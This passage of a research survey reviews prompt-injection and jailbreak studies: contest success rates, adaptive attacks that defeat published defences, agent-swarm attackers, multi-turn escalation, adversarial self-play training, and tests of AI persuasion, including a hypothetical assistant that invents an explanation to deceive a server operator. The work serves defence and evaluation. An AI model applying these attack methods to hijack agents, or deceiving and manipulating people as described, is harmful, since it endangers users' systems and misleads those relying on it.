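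Real results fall between these extremes. CAISI's staff tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks and succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When they tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent. It would have been almost 100 percent if each try had independently had a 57 percent chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later tries are more likely to succeed than the first.

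Averages can also hide differences in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that the agent often obeyed an instruction to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. A defender who wants to minimise expected loss should give this task more weight than it has in the average.

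### Two public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 policy violations, a success rate of about 3.4 percent per attempt. Planted text worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct messages to the agent.

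The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the attacks caused violations in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they caused violations in nearly all scenarios for most models. This is close to what independent tries would produce, since a 20 percent chance of success per try becomes an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries. The tries probably behaved this way because they drew on many different attacks, whereas CAISI repeated the same ones.

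In the later contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two contests used different scenarios and rules, so their rates don't measure how much models improved between them. The requirement to hide the action has a particularly large effect on the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but its reply met the other criteria in only about half of those cases.

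The Opus result also shows that real attempts can be far from independent. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on this model across 37 scenarios. If they had spread these evenly and each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Some scenarios were much harder than others, or contestants concentrated on the ones where they were making progress.

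More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all 13 models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

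### From strong models to weak ones

An attack that works on one model often works on others, but mostly when the first model is the harder one to attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 contest showed a similar pattern.

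These figures come from attacks that had already succeeded at least once, so they are much higher than the rates for fresh attempts. Contestants could also adapt a method that had worked on one model to attack another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Even on the same model, an attack doesn't always work twice. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

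When testers develop attacks on a substitute model, it matters whether that model is weaker or stronger than the target. If attacks developed on a cheap, weak model fail on a strong one, the tester has learned little about the strong one. An attacker with no access to the target can instead practise on the most robust model available to the public. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the most widely transferable attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions.

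One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single contestant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A defender who relies on several different models as a safeguard could therefore find that they fail together.

### Why fixed lists overstate safety

Developers often test a defence on a published list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences with adaptive attackers, which revised their attacks after seeing how the defended system responded. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

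Two of the defences tried to keep the agent's attention on its user, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, from 2 percent to 96 percent. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the outside text probably caused it. Attackers beat MELON 76 percent of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95 percent of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

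The paper's title refers to the order of moves. A real defender has to commit to a defence, and the attacker can study it before responding, as in a Stackelberg game. The order is reversed in a test that uses a fixed list of attacks, so the defender can prepare for them.

Testing an agent once against each kind of attack can greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Suppose there are 100 ways to attack an agent and its defence blocks 99 of them. The test will correctly report a success rate of 1 percent. But an attacker who tries them in turn will find the one that works within 100 tries, and can then repeat it with a success rate of 100 percent.

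CAISI's staff saw a similar jump when they worked with the UK AI Security Institute on attacks tailored to one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose from 11 percent with the best existing attack to 81 percent with the best new one. The staff tested the new attacks on different tasks from the ones used to develop them, so the attacks were not simply fitted to the test. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank and a travel service.

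A list of attacks can be too narrow in its goals as well as its methods. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that always pursue the same target with attacks that ask for something close to the user's task, such as a wrong answer to the user's question. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the fixed-target attacks succeeded 3.2 percent of the time. Attacks close to the user's task succeeded 36.7 percent of the time when the attacker wanted an incorrect result and 18.4 percent when the attacker wanted a harmful one. An instruction that resembles the user's task is presumably harder to recognise as coming from an attacker.

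Nasr and colleagues' results do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power, chose the method most likely to beat each defence and, when testing filters, let the attacker see the filter's confidence score. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters can stop less sophisticated attacks.

### When a failed attack proves little

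By autumn 2026, many older attacks had stopped working. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that less than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. However, the recorded attacks from a finished contest are another fixed list, so the low rate shows only that these models resist what people tried on earlier models.

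Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker to find out whether the problem was solved. The attacker is made up of teams of AI agents that search for a successful attack in parallel, share notes and see each other's best results. The researchers tested it in 100 simulated scenarios where the attacker's goal was a random, harmless action unrelated to the user's request. A model that would otherwise follow a planted instruction might refuse a harmful one because it recognises the harm. Using harmless goals rules out this reason for refusing, so the scenarios test only whether the model ignores instructions from the wrong source.

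The swarm could reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust in public tests. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Deepseek-4.1-Flash had very low resistance. Every target became easier to beat as the attacking model became more capable. The Gemini models ran without the extra protections that Google places around them. The results don't give the success rate for seriously harmful goals, but a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to an attack.

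A weak attacker can make any target look safe. Kurakin and colleagues also tried the only adaptive attacker whose code is public, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains why training an attacker directly on a robust model often fails. The attacker learns by comparing attempts that worked with attempts that didn't. If one attempt in 10,000 works and the attacker compares them in groups of 16, only about one group in 600 contains a success. The attacker learns nothing from the other groups, so it hardly improves.

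The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test by Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, in 85 realistic situations. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, and the report warns readers to be cautious when comparing results across models. Another model might resist Shade's attacks only because Shade was not trained against it.

Human attackers are also becoming scarcer. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that in 2024 clever contestants could usually beat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's autumn 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes. A falling success rate in such contests could reflect better models, fewer skilled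 attackers or both.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. At best, it can show that someone tried very hard to break the defence and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker. In their own tests on a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

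### Seven thousand attacks and a few tricks

Developers also use successful attacks as training data, but a large collection may have less variety than its size suggests. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and then retrained the model on the attacks each had found.

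| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks where an attack worked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining, on 40 test tasks | 19 hijacked (47.5%) | 11 hijacked (27.5%) |

The worst result is the highest success rate among three attacks that the retrained model had not been trained on. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, and the same was true in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

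They attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse that trick on task after task in slightly different words. Training on thousands of these variations teaches the model to resist a few tricks but leaves it vulnerable to others. The copied records in the data-poisoning attacks had a similar effect, since each copy counted as new evidence but contained no new information.

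The evidence is suggestive but weak, because if the two sets of 40 results were independent, a gap of eight or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. The collections also came from different attackers, so they may have differed in more than repetition. A better experiment would use one attacker and vary only the number of distinct techniques. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against the untrained model, so the result doesn't mean that training on attacks is worse than no training.

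Both attackers had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, had already reported that attackers learn to game such measures. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer did so by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The human contests could also overcount distinct successes, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one altered character could count as new.

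Some newer tools are designed to count techniques instead. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the diversity of its techniques as a separate result, while most earlier attackers were designed mainly to achieve a high success rate with few queries. PIPETTE, a system from the team that ran the retraining experiment, gives the attacker an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Because PIPETTE changes both at once, its results don't show how much the extra variety contributes.

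Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average against agents trained this way. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original, so its resistance to attack did not come merely from refusing to work. Attackers that revised their messages over about 250 tries still hijacked the agents in up to 10 percent of the 40 test tasks.

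## Training an attacking and a defending model against each other

Training a model on a fixed set of attacks prepares it only for the attacks in that set. Several research groups have instead trained an attacking model and a defending model together, so that each is trained against the latest version of the other. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get help the model would normally refuse.

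### One round of the game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, first posted in 2025, describe a method called Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both sides, which is known as self-play. A round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a request from a set in which half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
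2. The model, as the attacker, rewrites the request without changing its intent. A harmful request should look innocent, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
3. The model, as the defender, sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. A separate model acts as the judge. It labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The program turns these labels into rewards and adjusts the model so that choices with above-average rewards become more likely in each role.

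The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same amount, so the core of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also gets a small reward for keeping the original intent, and both roles get one for following the required format. The program sends the defender half of the requests without rewriting them so that it also trains on ordinary wording.

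In the older approach, one model stays frozen while the other learns. An attacker that finds a tactic that works against a frozen defender can repeat it for the rest of training. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way, 86 percent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, where both models learn, no tactic made up more than 30 percent of attacks, because a tactic stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it.

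### Why an unsafe answer cannot last

Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. They assume that the judge gives −1 to an unsafe answer, 0 to a plain refusal and up to 1 to an answer that is safe and useful. The defender is trained to raise the average score and the attacker is trained to lower it.

In an equilibrium, the defender doesn't give an unsafe answer to any prompt. If it did, the attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average down to −1. The attacker is already doing as well as it can in an equilibrium, so the average would already be −1. But the defender could then raise the average to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

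The proof works if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this leaves a gap. Suppose there are only two prompts, and the best safe answer scores 0.2 to the first and 1 to the second. The attacker always sends the first, and the defender gives its best answer. If the second prompt ever came up, the defender would answer it unsafely 40 percent of the time, for an average of

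0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

This is an equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching prompts, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to the second prompt, which the attacker never sends. Two in five answers to that prompt would still be unsafe.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect. The defender's reply must be the best one for each prompt separately, including prompts that the attacker never sends. Refusing scores at least 0 on any prompt, so the best reply does too. If the defender sometimes gave a worse reply, its average score on that prompt would fall, so every reply it might give must be among the best, and therefore safe. In the example, the defender would have to answer the second prompt safely every time.

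This second proof does not depend on the attacker. A defender that gives the best reply to every prompt is safe whatever the attacker does, so the theorem largely assumes what training has to achieve. Training an attacker is useful in practice because the defender cannot train on every prompt, and a good attacker finds the prompts where the defender most needs training.

### Blanket refusal and nonsense

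If the judge checked only for harm, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Rewards for answering harmless requests prevent this, but their size matters. Wen and colleagues set the reward for harmlessness at 1 and the reward for correctly refusing or answering at 0.5, with a penalty of the same size as each reward for getting it wrong. A refusal therefore earns 1.5 on a harmful request and 0.5 on a harmless one. A harmful answer to a harmful request earns −1.5, and a direct answer to a harmless request earns 1.5.

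This gives the defender the same kind of threshold as the server operator. The penalty is 1 for a needless refusal and 3 for a harmful answer, so refusing is better when the probability that the request is harmful exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. Half of the requests in training are harmful, so even if the attacker disguised them so well that the defender learned nothing from the wording, the defender should refuse every request.

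Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, identify another problem with zero-sum rewards. Their method, AdvGame, trains the defender to deflect harmful requests by offering safe, related information instead of a bare refusal. If the attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. The table shows this for a harmful request, with illustrative scores out of 10.

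| Defender's reply | Score for deflection | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gains as much from making the defender produce gibberish as from making it produce harmful instructions, and gibberish is probably easier to cause. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The game is no longer zero-sum, because gibberish is bad for both sides.

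This objection applies less to Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, whose judges label only harm and refusal. Under Wen and colleagues' rewards, a gibberish reply that the judge labels as harmless and not a refusal earns the defender 0.5 on a harmful request and 1.5 on a harmless one. On a harmful request, the attacker therefore gets a higher reward for causing gibberish than for causing a refusal, and a much higher one for causing a harmful answer. On a harmless request, the attacker gains nothing from gibberish, but there is a danger that the defender gets the full reward for a useless answer.

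In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender against each other on harmful requests but score the defender's helpfulness separately on harmless ones. Their method, AdvGRPO, rewards an attack only if the defender's answer is on topic and either harmful or detailed, which rules out gibberish. They also give the defender zero for answering an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, which it might otherwise do to evade the judge.

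### Four methods on one model

All four groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Self-RedTeam uses the same network for both roles, while the other three methods use separate ones. Paulus and colleagues argue that a network able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender if someone prompts it the right way. AdvGame updates both networks together. MAGIC and AdvGRPO alternate, freezing one network for 10 or 15 steps while the other learns.

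The table gives each group's own results before and after training. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless requests in misleading wording and supplied some or all of the training requests for every method. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online.

| Method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
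| Self-RedTeam | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% | 99% → 98% |
| MAGIC | 70% → 20% | 33% → 4% | 99% → 97% |
| AdvGame | 70% → 9% | 36% → 10% | 100% → 94% |
| AdvGRPO | 86% → 32% | 39% → 26% | 99% → 96% |

The untrained model's score on WildJailbreak ranges from 70 to 86 percent because the groups used different judges and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Two of the later groups also tested Self-RedTeam's published model on WildJailbreak. It gave harmful answers 41 percent of the time in Paulus and colleagues' test and 44 percent in Wen and colleagues', more than twice as often as the groups' own models.

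Training usually had little effect on general knowledge, but its effect on the quality of ordinary answers varied. Liu and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred their 14-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a stronger model. Self-play with private reasoning lowered this rate from 37 to 21 percent. The rate was 38 percent when they either mixed ordinary examples into the training or left out the private reasoning. MAGIC's version of the same model fell from 38 to 31 percent on a similar test. AdvGame's Qwen model improved from 56 to 61 percent on a different test of answer quality.

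AdvGame did worse in other ways on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 59 to 6 percent, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 99 to 70 percent. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to write the most misleading harmless requests, so the defender got too little practice at recognising them as harmless.

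It's hard to tell how much of AdvGame's success comes from its non-zero-sum rewards. The version closest to Self-RedTeam, with non-zero-sum rewards and separate networks, gave harmful answers to 22 percent of WildJailbreak requests, and Self-RedTeam to 41 percent. The full method lowered the rate to 8.5 percent. It has the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each alone, and it generates practice answers from a running average of recent versions of the model. Without the comparisons, the rate rose to 31 percent, and without the running average, it rose to 50 percent. These two choices mattered at least as much as the form of the game.

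### Holding the attacker fixed

The case for training both models depends on how well a defender does without an opponent that learns. Paulus and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that learned only to write in the required format. This defender gave harmful answers to 17 percent of WildJailbreak requests, compared with 8.5 percent for a defender whose attacker kept learning. On DAN, the figures were 15 and 10 percent. The two defenders' general usefulness was about the same.

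Wen and colleagues found the opposite for safety. When they froze an attacker already trained on examples of attacks, the defender gave harmful answers to 13 percent of WildJailbreak requests, compared with 20 percent when both models trained against each other. But the defender trained with the frozen attacker answered fewer ordinary harmless requests, 81 percent instead of 95 percent, and its general answers were worse.

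Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts, using the 14-billion-parameter model and ordinary examples for both. Self-play reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 51 to 37 percent but made no difference on DAN. Because the fixed set involved no attacker, this comparison can't separate the benefit of having an attacker from the benefit of letting it learn.

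The attacker's starting skill also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones and the defender otherwise dominates from the start. The average rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 22 percent with this preparation and 32 percent without it. A larger attacker also produced a safer defender. But the standard deviation between repeated runs was 5 percentage points with the preparation and 17 without it, and with only three runs of each, the 10-point difference could be chance. This variation also makes a gap of a few points between single runs in the other experiments weak evidence.

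### Do real runs reach the equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. In training, their defender avoided harm almost every time, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 49 percent of WildJailbreak's harmful requests. An attacker free to send any prompt would gain by sending one of the requests that drew a harmful answer, so the two models cannot be at the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

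A further test casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the game settled into an equilibrium. They had based it on testing attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. An attacker at equilibrium should do at least as well against its own defender as any other attacker, but theirs succeeded on 9 percent of 600 requests and an untrained attacker on 10.5 percent. The difference is small, but against the original Qwen model the trained attacker had done far better, succeeding on 58 percent of requests compared with the untrained attacker's 37 percent. The defender had learned to resist the attacker it trained against, and that attacker had found no new advantage.

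Stable rewards can also mean that the attacker has stopped exploring. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs, rewards levelled off after about 500 steps, while the attacks narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. Two methods meant to vary the attacker's wording did not solve the problem. The researchers suggest that this narrowness may explain why the defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN prompts.

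Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one equilibrium if the probability of each answer to each prompt can be set separately, which a real network cannot do. Even this equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety, because AdvGame penalises the defender for moving away from the original model. The defender's best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × exp(reward / β),

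where β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. If a safe answer has a reward 1 higher than an unsafe one, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An original model that gave the unsafe answer nine times in ten would still give it about once in 2,400 tries. An attacker who can try thousands of times could wait for it.

### What the judge misses

In both theorems, "safe" means that the judge gives the answer an acceptable score. The attacker gets no reward for a harmful answer that the judge scores as safe, so training gives it no incentive to find errors of this kind.

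In Wen and colleagues' results, the measured benefit of training depends on the judge. On 320 plainly worded harmful requests, two judges each rated about 25 percent of the untrained Qwen model's answers as harmful. After training, the rate was 2 percent according to the judge that had supplied the rewards and 13 percent according to the other, GPT-4o. The two judges' rates also differed for Self-RedTeam's model, at 5 and 19 percent respectively. That model was trained with a third judge, so the gap can't be explained entirely by models learning to satisfy the judge that rewards them. Wen and colleagues think that GPT-4o's finer scale makes it better at separating strong defences.

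Liu and colleagues checked for the same problem by training with one judge and testing with another. Results on most safety measures were better than when they used the same judge for both, which is evidence that their defender had learned something beyond the preferences of the judge it was trained with.

### Prompts the attacker never writes

During training, the attacker can send only some of the prompts that a real attacker could. It has to preserve the meaning of a request from the training set, and penalties or earlier training keep its writing close to ordinary language. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore covers only attackers who obey such limits.

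AdvGame's defenders remained vulnerable to attacks unlike those they were trained on. The Qwen defender complied with 7 to 10 percent of requests under two automated attacks that write readable text, but with 25 percent under one that searches for effective strings of characters, readable or not. Paulus and colleagues deliberately leave unreadable attacks to other defences, such as filters that detect improbable text. But readable attacks can also be unfamiliar. The Llama defender gave harmful answers to only 6 percent of WildJailbreak requests but to 42 percent of the DAN prompts, down only slightly from 49 percent before training.

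### Attacks that take several turns

In the games above, the attacker usually sends a single message. A real attacker can begin with harmless questions and work up to the request. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, treat such a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next. It has five parts:

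- The state is the conversation so far.
- The action is the attacker's next message.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each possible reply from the target model, and so of each possible next state.
- The reward is the harm score of the reply minus the harm score of the attacker's own message, which favours messages that look innocent.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

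The value of sending message a in state s is the average of

reward now + γ × (value of the next state).

Suppose a pushy message earns a reward of 0.1 now but makes the target refuse everything afterwards, while a harmless question earns nothing now but allows a follow-up worth 0.7. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the question is worth 0.63. An attacker that considers only the next reply would choose the pushy message, while one that has learned the value of whole conversations would choose the question.

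Belaire and colleagues split the attacker into one part that chooses a general approach for each turn, such as a persona to adopt, and another that writes the message. They work out which words mattered by hiding one or two at a time and measuring how much the score changes. In conversations of up to 30 turns with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full attacker succeeded on 95 percent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 35 percent for the message-writing part trained alone.

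They also found that many tests make attackers look stronger by showing the target only the latest message. In such tests, an older method called WildTeaming succeeded against the Llama model within five turns 65 percent of the time, but the rate fell to 10 percent when the target saw the whole conversation. The new attacker's rate fell only from 75 to 63 percent. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the new attacker did slightly better when the target saw the whole conversation, succeeding 41 percent of the time instead of 35.

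This model treats the target as fixed. If the defender is also learning, its reply to the same message in the same conversation will change during training, and the problem becomes a game again. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers for conversations of up to five turns against a frozen GPT-4.1. The best one succeeded on 91 percent of test requests, compared with 80 percent for a similar attacker limited to one message. But the defenders in their published comparisons had trained against single-message attackers.

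Defenders trained this way gain only modest protection against longer attacks. Wen and colleagues tried ten multi-turn strategies per harmful request on their 7-billion-parameter model. At least one strategy worked for 95 percent of the requests before training and 85 percent afterwards.

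## Testing AI models as the source of influence

A language model can be the attacker as well as the target. To measure how well it influences others, testers give it something to argue for and check whether the listener's opinion or choice changes. The listener can be a person or, for much less money, a second language model that stands in for one.

### Models on both sides

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds a benchmark based on Bayesian persuasion. A sender model argues for a claim from a debate website or a similar source, and a receiver model rates its support for the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender's gain is the rise in this rating. Seven senders argued 475 cases to the same receiver, Llama-3.1-8B.

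| Sender | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You conclude that larger models persuade better. But in the cleanest comparison, between two models from the Llama family, the larger one gained only 0.02 points more despite being almost nine times the size. Training may matter as much as size. Reinforcement learning raised the three-round gain of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 8-billion-parameter model's result.

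The theory predicts that an attacker's gains also depend on the receiver's starting belief. In the server example, the number of shutdowns an attacker can cause rises with the operator's prior until the prior reaches the threshold. Above that, the operator would shut down anyway, so the attacker gains nothing. Gains should therefore be largest for receivers with intermediate priors. Cheng and You found larger gains when the receiver began with medium to high confidence in the claim, and they regard this as a close match to the theory. The smaller gains with sceptical receivers do fit, but the theory also predicts that gains shrink when the receiver is already convinced.

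The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. In one round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Even the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, before its extra training, moved Mistral by 1.21.

Some of these gains are too large for a rational receiver, whose beliefs must not change on average. If the receiver picks the rating closest to its average estimate, rounding can lower the first rating by at most half a point and raise the last one by at most half a point, so the average gain cannot exceed 1. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 against Llama and 1.81 against Mistral. The claims may have been better supported than the receivers expected, or the receivers may have been easy to persuade.

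Cheng and You also had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and concluded from the reviews that Llama changed its position in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But the reviewers were judging the model's reactions, and nobody was trying to persuade them, so the check doesn't show that a person in the receiver's place would have changed position as much.

### Recommendation letters and bargaining

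*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had models play three standard examples from the theory in ordinary language. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. The professor gains 1 whenever a company hires a student. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, so it should hire anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. The professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which gets two-thirds of the students hired.

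In this version, a strategy is an instruction about how to write or read a letter, such as which tone to use. An algorithm keeps a pool of instructions for each side. It repeatedly prompts a language model for an instruction that does better against the other side's current mix of instructions, adds it to the pool and recalculates the mix. After ten rounds, the players' possible gain from switching to their best responses had fallen to about 0.1. The professor's letters described strong students accurately, as is optimal under the theory, and misdescribed some of the weak ones.

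The researchers normally show the receiver the sender's rule, to represent commitment. Removing this step had little effect on how often the sender lied, although in the theory persuasion collapses without commitment. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender's need for a good reputation can replace commitment. The simulated company may also not have reasoned about the professor's motives as a rational receiver would. The researchers also question how faithfully language models simulate people.

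In *Information Bargaining* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues screened their models before relying on them. They argue that long-term persuasion resembles bargaining, because the receiver can refuse to listen until the sender offers a more honest rule. In the letter example, the professor and the company each average 1/3 per student if the professor is honest. Under the professor's best rule, the professor averages 2/3 and the company gets nothing. The professor's advantage comes partly from knowing the students and partly from proposing the rule first.

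Lin and colleagues tested AI models using 87 versions of persuasion and bargaining games, 62 of which had known solutions. Only two of the five models, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, passed the screening on those 62. Their answers had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the correct ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for the three chat models. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate play, since a model that always claimed too much by the same amount would have a perfect correlation.

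When o3 played the long-term persuasion game, a side that always made the offer got 0.66 of the available 0.67. When the sides took turns, the one whose offer was accepted got 0.49 on average. This was fairer, as Lin and colleagues had predicted, but still some way from an equal split.

The screening also casts doubt on Cheng and You's benchmark, which uses a small chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the receiver. Nobody had checked whether this model could solve such games. If it can't, a sender that scores well against it may have learned what sways a poor reasoner.

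### Belief, choice, harm and deception

Tests on people avoid this problem, but they measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose the server's alarm has rung, the probability of an attack is 14 percent, and an AI assistant is trying to get the operator to leave the server running. The operator shuts the server down if they think the probability is above 10 percent. If the assistant lowers the operator's estimate to 12 percent, it changes their belief but not their choice. Lowering the estimate to 9 percent changes both.

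Whether the new choice harms the operator depends on the facts. If 14 percent was right, leaving the server on raises the expected loss by $4,000. If the assistant had correctly pointed out that the alarm was broken, the same change of mind would have saved money.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. The assistant deceives the operator if it invents a maintenance test to explain the alarm and the operator believes the explanation. If the operator shuts the server down anyway, the deception does no financial harm. An assistant can do harm without deception, for instance by repeating an honest mistake in the log.

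### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

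| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

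The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

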